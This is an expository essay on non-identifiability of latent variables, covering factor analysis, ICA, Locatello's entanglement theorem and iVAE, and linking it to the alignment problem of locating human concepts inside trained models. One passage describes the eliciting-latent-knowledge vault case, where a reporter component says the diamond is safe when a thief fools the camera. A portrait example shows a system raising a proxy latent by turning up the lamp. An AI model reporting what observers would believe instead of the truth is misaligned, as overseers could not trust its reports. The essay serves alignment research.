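# Non-identifiability of latent variables and the problem of pointing at concepts inside trained models

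## What would it mean to point at a concept inside a trained model?

A latent variable is a quantity that a model infers from observations rather than observes directly. Doctors infer an infection from a fever, and economists infer consumer confidence from what people buy. Statisticians found decades ago that very different sets of latent variables can explain the same observations equally well, in which case more data of the same kind will not distinguish them. They call such a model non-identifiable. This matters to AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue what people want, because much of what people want concerns things nobody observes directly, such as whether a patient is in pain or an adviser is honest. An engineer who wants a system to pursue honesty, and not just the appearance of it, has to find something in the system's model of the world that represents honesty.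 The model may contain no such thing, or it may contain several candidates.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth describes this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He imagines an AI that tries to learn a person's wishes by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. One world contains a genocide in a country she seldom hears about. She would prefer the world without it, but the pictures do not show it, so she ranks the two alike. If a few photographs of mass graves reach her, probably through news broadcasts, she ranks those worlds low, and the AI may conclude that she objects only to mass killing that makes the news.

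The AI in this story has learned to satisfy her estimate of how things are, but her preference was about how things actually are. Wentworth makes this gap precise by treating the person as a textbook Bayesian agent. She has a world model, which is a set of variables linked by cause and effect, and she takes the action with the highest expected utility. Very few of the variables are raw sense data. Trees, cars, other people and their feelings are all latent, and her utility is a function of these latent variables. She has to maximize expected utility because she does not know their values, and she will never learn many of them. For example, she may want a man who went missing ten years ago to have had a happy life, and never find out whether he did. Her behaviour is also a poor guide to her preferences, because if she cannot affect a stranger's happiness, none of her choices reveals how much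 she cares about it.

An AI that is to help her therefore needs to know "what functions of what variables (if any)" in the world, or in another agent's model of it, correspond to the latent variables in her model. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. Some latent variables may correspond to nothing. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are, and it is unclear what an AI should do for her if there are no ghosts. Other concepts are easier to match. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien with a very different world model could still notice that examining one tree gives information about the next. In general, though, an AI that plans with the human's world model may make wrong predictions, while a better model may not contain the variables that her utility depends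 on.

In a follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Abram Demski thought the ghost example was too easy, because if ghosts don't exist, none of them can be unhappy. He made it harder by imagining a person whose whole case for honesty, diligence and not murdering her relatives rests on the ghosts of her ancestors. If she learned that the ghosts weren't real, she could keep the conduct and drop the explanation, or drop everything the ghosts had justified, and she would not trust her first reaction to choose well. Depression is his more realistic example. People talk about it as one hidden condition that causes many symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. An AI that modelled every one of those links might have no variable for depression. People would still want the AI to reduce depression, and not just convince them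 that it was gone.

Demski also doubted that the solution is to find the most faithful available translation between the two models, because sometimes no good translation exists. He proposed testing whether the person, by their own standards, would judge that the AI's estimate of the variable tracks the truth. For example, a patient can come to trust a psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed she is more than her own, without sharing the psychiatrist's theory. This test seems more sensible to me, though it still requires some quantity inside the AI to serve as the estimate.

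A *pointer* is a rule that picks out the quantity in a model's internal state that a human concept refers to, so that someone can state a goal over it. Having a pointer does not make a system aligned, since the system might represent happiness perfectly well and pursue something else. A pointer also requires more than sensible answers about happiness. Such answers are evidence that something inside the system carries the relevant information, but they do not identify which internal quantity that is, or show whether it would keep tracking happiness in situations unlike those in which people checked the answers.

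### Latent variables that the data cannot separate

In its simplest form a latent variable model consists of a probability distribution over latent variables *z* and a *mixing function* *f* that turns them into observations *x*, usually with some noise added:

x = f(z) + noise

*Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) gives an example from genetics, where *x* lists the measured activity of many genes in a cell and *z* describes the biological processes behind it. For image generators, *x* is the pixels and *z* describes features such as content and style.

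Two models are *observationally equivalent* if they assign the same probabilities to every possible observation. A model is *identifiable* in the strict sense if this never happens between two different settings of its parameters. In symbols, write θ for the parameters and P(x; θ) for the probabilities that they imply. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, require that

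P(x; θ₁) = P(x; θ₂) for all x implies θ₁ = θ₂

They stress that identifiability is a property of the model, not of the method used to estimate it. If a model is not identifiable, neither a better algorithm nor a larger sample of the same kind can make it so.

For example, suppose an instrument measures only the area of a rectangle, and a model explains the reading as the product *ab* of two unobserved sides. A reading of 6 fits a = 2 and b = 3, but it fits a = 1 and b = 6 equally well, as it does any other pair made by multiplying one side by a positive number and dividing the other by the same number. Repeating the measurement wouldn't help, but measuring the perimeter would, because the 2-by-3 rectangle has a perimeter of 10 and the 1-by-6 rectangle has a perimeter of 14. Even then, an area of 6 and a perimeter of 10 don't determine which side is *a* and which is *b*.

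Hyvärinen and his co-authors give a probabilistic version. A computer simulates a coin by drawing a hidden number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then reporting heads if the number is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so an observer who sees only the tosses cannot learn the scale of the hidden number. For example, heads comes up about 69 per cent of the time whether μ is 1 and σ is 2 or μ is 2 and σ is 4.

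In both examples the data leave something open without leaving everything open. The useful question is therefore how much freedom remains, and Moran and Aragam show how to express it. Take any invertible transformation *m* of the latent variables. Replace *z* by m(z), and replace the mixing function by one that first undoes *m* and then applies *f*:

x = f(m⁻¹(m(z))) + noise

The observations come out the same, although the latent variables may now mean something else. If the altered mixing function and the altered distribution of latents both satisfy the modeller's assumptions, the new model is a legitimate rival and no data will exclude *m*. The *ambiguity class* is the set of all transformations that meet this condition. Xi and Bloem-Reddy introduced it in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) as the "indeterminacy set". A model is *identifiable up to an ambiguity class* when every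 pair of observationally equivalent models has latents related by some transformation in the class.

### From a change of order to a complete scramble

Some ambiguity classes matter much more than others. Suppose a model has two latent variables, *h* for a person's happiness and *s* for how much she smiles, and a second model fits the same data.

| Ambiguity class | What the rival's latents might be | What has become of happiness |
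|---|---|---|
| Reordering | s, h | Intact, in an unknown position |
| Rescaling each coordinate | 10h, −2s | Intact, in unknown units and perhaps with the sign reversed |
| Bending each coordinate | h³, eˢ | Still separate from smiling, but equal steps in happiness are no longer equal |
| Linear mixing | h + s, h − s | Spread over both coordinates, in fixed proportions |
| Arbitrary nonlinear mixing | Any invertible function of h and s together | Spread over both coordinates, in proportions that vary from case to case |

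The rows are only roughly ordered. Bending distorts a variable's scale without blending it with other variables, while linear mixing blends variables without bending their scales, so neither class contains the other. Blending is usually the worse problem for someone looking for happiness in the model, because no single coordinate represents happiness any longer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives the example of an audio model in which one latent seems to stand for speech and another for music. If the ambiguity class includes mixing, an equally good model blends speech and music across several latents, so the clean labels depended on which solution training happened to find.

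Researchers have named these levels. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) uses "strong identifiability" when the latents are recovered up to reordering, rescaling and shifts, and "weak identifiability" when they may also be multiplied by a matrix. Machine-learning researchers often use the term "disentangled", which Moran and Aragam define as recovering the true latents up to reordering and a separate, possibly nonlinear transformation of each. Block identifiability, one of the levels in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024), is an intermediate case. Variables may mix freely within a group but not across groups, so a model might isolate "everything about the speaker's mood" without separating happiness from calm.

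Which row of the table applies depends on the assumptions. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) contrasts probabilistic principal component analysis, a classical method with a linear mixing function, with general deep latent variable models. In the classical method, the latent variables are ambiguous up to rotation. In general deep models, the ambiguity includes every smooth invertible remapping of the latent space. Modern generative models are deep, and impossibility theorems show that they remain in the bottom row without further assumptions.

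### Three questions about the same concept

That result alone does not show that nobody can point at happiness inside a trained network, because that conclusion combines three questions that can have different answers.

Pointing at a concept inside a trained model raises three questions. The first is *uniqueness*, or whether all models that fit the data equally well have the same latent variables, up to a mild class of ambiguities. The second is *location*, or whether a particular network, whose weights an engineer can inspect, contains a single variable for the concept. The third is *reference*, or whether the evidence people can supply, such as labelled examples, is enough to identify the variable they mean.

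*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes a weaker form of uniqueness, in which a method produces the same representation on every training run, from a stronger form, in which that representation also matches the process that generated the data. A hundred networks could learn the same representation and all misrepresent that process in the same way. The theorems behind the bottom row of the table show that models with few assumptions lack the stronger form.

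Non-identifiability does not settle whether a concept can be located inside a particular trained network. Suppose two networks have learned to predict that a rectangle's area is 6. One stores 2 and 3 and multiplies them, and the other does the same with 1 and 6. The area readings cannot favour either network. Yet an engineer who opens the first network will find a 2 in it, and if she overwrites it with a 4, the predicted area doubles. Non-identifiability is a property of a whole set of possible models, but she is examining one of them, and training has already fixed its internal variables. She also has an advantage over most scientists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that a trained network is fully accessible and open to arbitrary interventions, which is not true of a brain or an economy.

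Attempts to locate a concept can also fail for separate reasons. The same paper treats explaining a network as a further inference problem, in which several explanations may fit the record of the network's computations equally well. A network might also calculate areas from a large table without storing any side lengths. Uniqueness would not rule this out, because all good models might carry the same information about a concept without any of them keeping it in one place. Answering either question therefore leaves the other open, and the question of location calls for experiments on actual networks.

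Because latent variables are not uniquely determined by what can be observed, a network can predict as well as the true model without containing that model's variables, such as happiness. We also can't assume that a variable found once will have a counterpart after every retraining. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell start from this problem, with two agents who agree about everything observable but may still have different latent variables.

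Even after the engineer has found her variable, she still has to ask what it refers to. The 2 behaves like a side of a rectangle in the network's arithmetic, but if the real rectangle measures 1 by 6, it is not the length of either side, and people who have only seen areas cannot tell her that. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a more worrying version in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. An AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. Its engineers train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence. One possible reporter translates the predictor's state into human terms. Another works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its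 answer. If the labels contain no mistakes, both score perfectly in training. But when a thief fools the camera, the first reporter says that the diamond is gone and the second says that it is safe.

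## Why can many sets of latent variables fit the same observations?

The problem is oldest and simplest in factor analysis, the classical statistical method for explaining correlated measurements by a few hidden factors. Suppose a school gives its pupils a reading test and an arithmetic test, and records each score as points above or below the average. An analyst explains the scores by two factors, s₁ and s₂. They are independent of each other, and each follows a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Leaving out measurement noise, her model is

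reading = 4s₁ + 3s₂
arithmetic = 5s₂

She interprets s₂ as a general ability that affects both tests and s₁ as a verbal skill that affects only reading. A colleague prefers a model with two other factors of the same kind:

reading = 5r₁
arithmetic = 3r₁ + 4r₂

Now general ability is r₁, and r₂ is a special skill with numbers. Both models imply that each test has a standard deviation of 5 and that the two scores have a correlation of 0.6. Means, variances and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution, so the two models predict the same distribution of scores. But the same scores can correspond to different abilities in each model. Suppose a girl scores 5 points above average in reading and average in arithmetic. In the first model, she has average general ability and a strong verbal skill (s₁ = 1.25, s₂ = 0). In the second, she has above-average general ability and a weakness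 with numbers (r₁ = 1, r₂ = −0.75).

The colleague's factors are a rotation of the analyst's:

r₁ = 0.8s₁ + 0.6s₂
r₂ = −0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂

In general, if **A** is the matrix that mixes the factors and **U** is any rotation, then

x = **A**s = (**AU**⁻¹)(**U**s)

The rotated factors **U**s have the same distribution as the original ones because the joint density of independent standard Gaussian values depends only on the distance from the centre. Hyvärinen and colleagues also explain the difficulty by counting. The covariances of *n* measurements supply about n²/2 numbers, while a square mixing matrix has n² entries. With ten tests and ten factors, there are 55 variances and covariances to determine 100 unknowns.

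### Why non-Gaussian sources escape the rotation

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) keeps the linear mixing and the independent factors, called sources, but assumes that the sources are not Gaussian. Engineers use it to separate overlapping signals in recordings. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, described it as an extension of principal component analysis, which can only remove correlations. Uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other, so ICA uses the stronger condition of independence to find the sources.

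For example, suppose two independent sources are each uniform between −1 and 1, so that their values fill a square evenly. Rotating the square by 45 degrees stands it on one corner. The new coordinates are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because when one takes its largest value the other must be zero. An analyst who requires independent sources can therefore reject the rotated version. This test would fail for Gaussian sources with equal variance, because their joint distribution is round and stays the same under any rotation.

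Hyvärinen and his co-authors give a short proof for sources with smooth densities. The analyst first standardises the recordings so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which leaves only a rotation to find. With two sources the rest of the argument is brief. Let L₁ and L₂ be the logarithms of the two sources' probability densities, and let r₁ and r₂ be rival sources that someone obtains by rotating the true ones through an angle φ. The log density of the rivals is

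L₁(r₁ cos φ + r₂ sin φ) + L₂(−r₁ sin φ + r₂ cos φ)

If the rivals are independent, this expression must split into one part that depends only on r₁ and another that depends only on r₂. Differentiating it once by r₁ and once by r₂ must then give zero:

sin φ cos φ [L₁″(u) − L₂″(v)] = 0

Here *u* and *v* are the values of the true sources, and the equation must hold for every combination of them. If φ is a multiple of 90 degrees, it always holds, and the rotation only reorders the sources or flips their signs. Otherwise L₁″ and L₂″ must equal the same constant everywhere, and only the Gaussian distribution has a log density with a constant second derivative. So two non-Gaussian sources allow no rotation that mixes them, and the same is true when one source is Gaussian and the others are not. Darmois and Skitovich proved a more general version of this result in the 1950s.

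The same fact suggests a way to find the sources. Mixing independent sources usually makes them more Gaussian. For example, one die shows each number equally often, but the total of two dice is most often 7, and adding more dice brings the distribution of the total closer to a bell curve. An algorithm can therefore search for the combinations of recordings that are least Gaussian. This recovers the sources, with only mild ambiguity about their order, scale and sign.

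### Percentiles within percentiles

ICA depends on linear mixing, but few of the latent variables people care about mix linearly. For example, the brightness of a pixel in a portrait is not a weighted sum of the sitter's mood and the lighting. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if the mixing function can be any smooth, invertible function, there are always infinitely many solutions.

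Their construction, which generalises one by Darmois, is easy to follow with the heights and weights of adults. These are correlated, so they can't themselves be independent sources. Replace a woman's height by her percentile among all adults, and her weight by her percentile among adults of exactly her height:

y₁ = P(height ≤ hers)
y₂ = P(weight ≤ hers | height = hers)

At every height, the values of y₂ spread evenly between 0 and 1, so y₁ gives no information about y₂. The pair also preserves everything in the data, since anyone with the population's statistics can work out her height from y₁ and then her weight from y₂. It therefore meets every requirement for a pair of independent sources with an invertible mixing function. A third measurement, such as waist size, becomes a percentile among people who share both y₁ and y₂. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) gives the general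 step, in which *b* is the observed value of the next measurement *x* and the *a*'s are the values already computed:

yₘ₊₁ = P(x ≤ b | y₁ = a₁, …, yₘ = aₘ)

The construction works for any data with a smooth distribution, whatever produced them, so getting independent sources from it is no evidence that they are the true ones. It also works from any starting point. An analyst could begin with weight and then take height percentiles among people of the same weight, or begin with body mass index. Each choice gives a different pair of independent sources. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it an "absurd case" that any observed variable can count as one of the independent components if independence is the only requirement.

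Non-Gaussianity no longer helps identify the sources. Once the analyst has percentiles, she can transform each one separately to have any distribution, so she can match the distributions of the true sources exactly without having found the sources. She can also apply any area-preserving map to the square of percentile pairs, and the new coordinates will again be independent and uniform. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) lists the conditional percentiles and these area-preserving maps as two general ways to construct spurious solutions.

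### A scrambled rival for every model

A defender of representation learning could still hope that the true latents differ from spurious ones in some visible way, for instance in their distribution. A theorem by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, rules this out for independent latents. Let z consist of two or more independent latent variables with a probability density. Then infinitely many invertible functions *f* exist such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z and, at almost every point,

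∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j

The second condition means that changing any one true latent changes every rival latent. Locatello and his co-authors call such latents completely entangled.

To see how the proof works, imagine a collection of portraits in which only two things vary, the sitter's happiness and the brightness of the room. The two are independent, and each is measured as a percentile between 0 and 1. The construction has four steps.

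1. Replace each latent by its percentile, which makes it uniform. Happiness and brightness are already percentiles, so nothing changes here.
2. Replace each percentile by the value at that percentile of a standard bell curve. A percentile of 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.9 becomes about 1.28.
3. Rotate the pair. With a rotation of 45 degrees, (a, b) becomes ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2). The result is again a pair of independent standard Gaussian variables.
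4. Map back, first from the bell curve to percentiles and then from percentiles to the original scale.

An average sitter in average light, (0.5, 0.5), becomes (0, 0) in the second step, and a rotation leaves that point in place, so she ends where she began. A happier sitter in the same light, at (0.9, 0.5), becomes (1.28, 0), then about (0.906, 0.906) after the rotation, and finally about (0.818, 0.818). Here are four cases:

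| Happiness | Brightness | First rival latent | Second rival latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.182 | 0.818 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.965 |

Raising happiness alone changes both rival latents, but neither measures happiness. The second has the same value for a happy sitter in ordinary light as for a sitter of ordinary happiness in bright light. If an engineer mistook it for happiness and built a system to increase it, the system could do so by turning up the lamp, without making the sitter any happier.

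She could not tell the two models apart from the portraits, because the rival model's mixing function undoes the four steps before it generates the picture. If a learning method finds a representation that separates happiness from brightness, that representation is entangled with respect to the rival model, which fits equally well. Other angles give other rival models, and with more latents the proof gives an infinite family of suitable matrices.

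This construction uses the same rotation as factor analysis. The first two steps turn the latents into Gaussian variables, whose distribution doesn't change under rotation, and the last step restores the original distribution. The construction doesn't work for linear mixing, because the nonlinear transformations in the second and fourth steps would make the alternative model's mixing nonlinear. Hyvärinen and colleagues observe that many deep generative models assume Gaussian latents from the start, so their latents can be rotated without these transformations.

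The theorem applies only to independent latents, which excludes pairs such as happiness and smiling. Locatello and his co-authors expected a similar result to hold for dependent latents, and the percentile construction makes that plausible. We could first convert happiness and smiling into two independent uniform variables, such as a person's percentile for happiness and their percentile for smiling among equally happy people. We could then rotate as before and reverse the conversion, which would restore the original joint distribution. Dependence alone is therefore unlikely to make the concepts identifiable.

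### Twelve thousand trained models

The theorem proves that scrambled rivals exist, but not that training would ever produce one. In the same 2019 paper, Locatello and colleagues tested how often six methods of the time separated the latents in practice. All were versions of the variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a few latents and the other rebuilds the image from them. Each method added its own penalty to encourage independent latents. The seven datasets consisted of small pictures, such as simple shapes, toy objects and rendered cars, whose true factors of variation the researchers knew.

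The researchers gave every model the same architecture with ten latents, tried six penalty strengths for each method, and repeated every setting with 50 random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. This produced 12,600 models. They used six scores to measure how well the learned latents matched the true factors.

The choice of method explained on average only 37 per cent of the variance in these scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the seed accounted for the rest. In many cases a lucky run with a bad setting scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one. The penalties reduced the dependence between latents sampled from the models, but for most methods the averages that researchers use as the representation became more correlated as the penalty grew. Even latents that passed a test of independence might not have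 been the true ones, for the reasons above.

Differences between seeds alone would only weakly support the theorem, because some runs might have trained badly, and a researcher could then pick out the good ones by how well they fit the data. Locatello and his co-authors therefore compared the disentanglement scores with quantities that need no labels, including the image reconstruction error and the training objective. They found some correlations but no clear pattern that would help in choosing a model.

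They also tried choosing settings on a dataset with known factors and using them on another. When only the random seed changed, the chosen setting matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7 per cent of the time. This fell to 59.3 per cent on a different dataset, and to 54.9 per cent, not much better than chance, when the score changed as well.

The longer journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), extended the study to over 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same main conclusion. It also found that the scores sometimes disagree, partly because they are based on different definitions of disentanglement. These older results concern small autoencoders trained on toy pictures, so the 37 per cent is not an estimate for today's language models. But they refute the belief, common at the time, that a penalty for dependence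 between latents reliably recovers the true ones.

### The room that the theorem leaves

The theorem concerns *arbitrary* generative models, and Locatello and his co-authors noted that the task may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a suitable inductive bias can exploit. An *inductive bias* is anything that leads a learning method to prefer one solution to another that fits equally well, such as the architecture of a network or a penalty on complicated functions. They argued that assumptions must cover both the model and the data, because the bias has to narrow the solutions to a particular set, and that set has to match the process that generated the data.

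The second requirement is the harder one. A preference for simple functions selects the right latents only if the real mixing function is simple by the learning method's standard. In the portrait example, the rival's mixing function takes a needless detour through bell curves and a rotation, but only because the example started from happiness and brightness. Had it started from the rival latents, the model with happiness and brightness would have contained the detour.

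Some later work makes such standards precise by restricting the mixing function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) had already tried this in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, using *conformal* functions, which preserve the angles at which curves cross. In two dimensions, and under some further assumptions, they obtained a solution unique up to a rotation. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* later proved a broader identifiability result for conformal maps.

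In the portrait example, suppose we take a small step in each rival latent from the rival's point (0.818, 0.818). The two steps are at right angles in the rival's coordinates, but the corresponding changes in happiness and brightness point in directions about 133 degrees apart. If the original mixing function preserves angles, the rival's function cannot, so the assumption excludes the rival's function.

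Conformal functions are a very narrow class. By a nineteenth-century theorem of Liouville, in three or more dimensions they are only combinations of shifts, rotations, reflections, changes of scale and inversions in a sphere. A camera probably doesn't turn mood and lighting into pixels in such a restricted way. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) proposed a looser restriction to exclude the common counterexamples. Roughly, the changes that different latents cause in the observations must be perpendicular to one another, but can differ in size. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* gives a full proof of identifiability for conformal maps, but its results for this wider class only suggest identifiability.

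Another approach assumes that each latent affects only some of the measurements. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) gives sparsity conditions of this kind, under which independent sources can be identified up to their order and a separate invertible transformation of each. Suppose happiness changed only the sitter's face and the lamp lit only the wall behind her. Each rival latent would then affect both the face and the wall, so a method that minimized the number of dependencies would select the original pair. The assumption is more credible for separate machines in a factory than for moods, which affect a person's face, voice and choice of words.

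Some restrictions that sound strong achieve little on their own. Requiring the mixing function to preserve volume would not exclude the rival in the portrait example, because the construction moves points around the unit square without changing any area. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* uses volume preservation only alongside other conditions, where it helps reduce the remaining nonlinear distortion of each latent to a linear rescaling.

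Observations cannot confirm any of these restrictions, because whenever a model that satisfies the restriction fits, scrambled models that violate it fit equally well. They can only refute a restriction, when no mixing function it permits fits. A researcher who relies on sparsity therefore needs some other reason to think that the world is sparse in that way. This is one attraction of the alternative, which leaves the mixing function almost unrestricted and adds information about the latents, such as the order of observations in time, a label that shifts the latents' distribution, or the effects of interventions.

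## Which assumptions make the latent variables unique again?

Suppose a note on the back of each portrait records the occasion, such as a wedding, a funeral or a school photo day. The sitter's happiness and the brightness of the room both tend to vary with the occasion, though the note records neither. An *auxiliary variable* is an extra observed quantity, like the occasion, that shifts the distribution of the latents but doesn't change the mixing function. Class labels, time indices and the previous frame of a video can all serve as auxiliary variables. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) proved that enough variation of this kind makes the latents of a deep generative model identifiable up to fairly mild ambiguities.

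### A label that shifts the latents

Their model, the identifiable variational autoencoder or iVAE, keeps the form x = f(z) + noise. The mixing function can be as complicated as the modeller likes, provided it is *injective*, which means that two different settings of the latents never produce the same noise-free picture. The new ingredient is the distribution of the latents. Given the label *u*, they must be independent of one another, and each must follow an *exponential family*, a set of distributions that share the same few statistics and differ only in the weights on them:

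p(z | u) = ∏ᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ) / Zᵢ(u)] exp[Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)]

Here *i* indexes the *n* latents and *j* indexes the *k* statistics of each latent. The T's are the statistics and the λ's are their weights, which depend on the label. Qᵢ is a fixed function, and Zᵢ makes the probabilities add up to one. For a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the statistics are z and z², and their weights are μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²). So *k* is 2 if the label changes both the mean and the variance, and 1 if it changes only one of them.

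The label helps because rotated latents that are independent under one label can be correlated under another. For example, happiness and brightness might be independent and follow bell curves, each with variance 1 in school photos. At weddings, where some guests are delighted and others are miserable, the variance of happiness rises to 4 while that of brightness stays at 1. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees, as in the scrambled models of the previous section, gives latents that are still independent in school photos but have a correlation of 0.6 at weddings. The analyst can reject these latents because they violate the requirement of independence given the label.

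To rule out nonlinear alternatives too, Khemakhem and colleagues compare two models that predict the same distribution of pictures for every label. Both models assume the same noise distribution, so the effect of the noise can be removed first. The log-probability of a picture then has three parts. The first depends only on the picture and contains everything unknown about how *f* stretches and bends the latent space. The second depends only on the label, and the third is the sum of statistics times weights. Subtracting the equation for one reference label from each of the others cancels the first part and leaves one linear equation in the statistics for each remaining label.

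There are nk statistics to solve for, so the proof needs nk equations and therefore **nk + 1** distinct values of the label. For two latents whose means and variances both vary, that makes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 occasions. The five must also differ in sufficiently varied ways. If happiness and brightness always shifted together in fixed proportion, the equations would repeat one another, however many occasions the analyst collected. When the equations are independent, they give

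T(f⁻¹(x)) = A T̃(f̃⁻¹(x)) + c

The tildes mark the rival model, *A* is an invertible *nk* × *nk* matrix, and *c* is a list of constants. The remaining ambiguity is a linear mixing of the statistics rather than an arbitrary transformation.

Whether *A* can be restricted further depends on how the label changes the latents' distributions. If each latent has two or more statistics and the functions are smooth enough, *A* is a block permutation, which matches the statistics of each true latent to those of exactly one rival latent. If the latents are Gaussian and the label changes both their means and their variances, only their order, scale and shift remain undetermined. This is because the matching makes both z and z² at most quadratic in the rival latent. If z contained a squared term, z² would contain a fourth power, so z must be linear in the rival latent.

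With only one statistic per latent, *A* still reduces to a reordering with changes of scale if the statistic is not monotonic, meaning that it rises in some places and falls in others. The statistic z² meets this condition because it falls and then rises, but z only rises. This matters when the label changes only the means of Gaussian latents. Suppose the average sitter is happier at weddings than in school photos, but the spread of happiness is the same in both. If we rotate the latents, their averages rotate too, and the rotated latents are still independent on every occasion. Adding more occasions of the same kind doesn't help, so a label that changes only the averages cannot separate happiness from brightness in this model.

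Khemakhem and colleagues tested the iVAE on artificial data made by mixing five latents with a neural network. The latents' distributions changed across 40 time segments. After each recovered latent was matched to its best partner among the true ones, the average correlation was more than 0.95. An ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed for disentanglement did much worse. Another test included an older method that trains a classifier to tell the segments apart. When a single measurement was enough to identify the segment, the classifier did well without separating the latents. The iVAE avoided this problem because it has to model the whole distribution of the data.

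The published paper also claimed identifiability for discrete observations, but a corrigendum withdrew that claim. The proof fails because a continuous range of latent values cannot map injectively into a finite set of observations. Simulations on discrete data still suggested that recovery was possible, but proving it would need different methods. Text consists of discrete tokens, so the theorem does not directly cover it.

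For human concepts, a more serious difficulty is that the latent variables must be independent given the label. Happier guests at a wedding still smile more, so an iVAE that described happiness and smiling as independent given the occasion would be wrong about how they are related, which someone pointing at happiness needs to understand.

### Structure without labels

The notes sort the portraits into groups, and a model might find those groups without the notes if they are distinct enough. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the latents come from a *Gaussian mixture*, a population of bell-shaped clusters, and that the mixing function is piecewise linear, like a surface made of flat pieces. Networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, compute such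 functions. Nobody has to observe the clusters or know how many there are, and the latents may depend on one another within a cluster.

With a further condition on the mixing function, these assumptions identify the distribution of the latents up to an affine transformation, which is a linear map plus a shift. Roughly, the mixing function is linear on a small enough patch, so the data there show a piece of the Gaussian mixture that has not been bent. The density of a Gaussian mixture is so smooth that any small piece determines the whole. Two models that agree on the data must therefore have latent distributions that differ only by an affine transformation. The rival model from the previous section does not meet these assumptions, because it bends the latents through bell curves and percentiles.

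Kivva and colleagues then add stronger conditions that also identify the mixing function and leave only the order, scale and shift of the latents ambiguous. In the wedding example, clusters can rule out rotations if happiness and brightness are independent within each of two clusters, and happiness varies more in one cluster than in the other while brightness varies equally in both. A rotation that mixes the two variables then produces a pair that is correlated in at least one cluster. With only one cluster, the model is an ordinary variational autoencoder with Gaussian latents, and rotations can't be ruled out.

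These assumptions don't reduce flexibility, because a mixture with enough clusters, or a large enough ReLU network, can approximate any distribution. Kivva and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it also makes the guarantee more fragile, because a piecewise linear function with enough small pieces can approximate the scrambled rival arbitrarily closely. The theorem rules out a perfect fit by the rival, but a finite sample may not reveal the difference.

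An older and stricter version of the sparsity assumption from the previous section requires each latent to have a *pure child*, which is a measurement that depends on that latent alone. Take the reading and arithmetic tests from the factor analysis example, and add a spelling test that depends only on verbal skill:

spelling = 5s₁
reading = 4s₁ + 3s₂
arithmetic = 5s₂

Each factor now has a pure child. In the colleague's rotated model, reading depends only on r₁, but no test depends only on r₂, so an analyst who requires one pure child per factor can reject that model. This requirement is enough here because both analysts assume independent factors. If factors may be correlated, a third analyst could treat reading and spelling as the pure children of two new factors and explain arithmetic as a combination of both. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via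 Interventions*, list several results that require two pure children per latent in linear models with causally related latents and non-Gaussian noise.

A psychologist can design a spelling test to be a pure child, but ordinary text is unlikely to contain one for happiness, because people also write "I'm so happy" to be polite or sarcastic.

### One experiment for each latent

*Causal representation learning* tries to recover latents that affect one another, together with the graph of causes and effects among them. It relies mainly on *interventions*, which change the mechanism that sets one latent and leave the other mechanisms as they were. For example, a photographer could flip a coin before each portrait to decide whether to tell the sitter to smile or keep a straight face. If everyone obeys, this is a *perfect* intervention on smiling, because smiling no longer depends on happiness. If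 she only asks people to smile less, the intervention is *soft*, or imperfect, because smiling still depends on happiness, but more weakly.

To see what interventions contribute, suppose that smiling equals happiness plus an independent term *e*, and that a camera supplies two measurements:

smile = happiness + e
x₁ = happiness + smile
x₂ = happiness − smile

A rival model keeps happiness as a latent but replaces smiling with *e*, the part of smiling that happiness doesn't explain. In this model, x₁ = 2 × happiness + e and x₂ = −e. Both models fit the data, and both still fit if someone intervenes on happiness alone and changes how much it varies. Squires and colleagues give a numerical example with the same structure, in which two latents are causally linked in one model and independent in the other.

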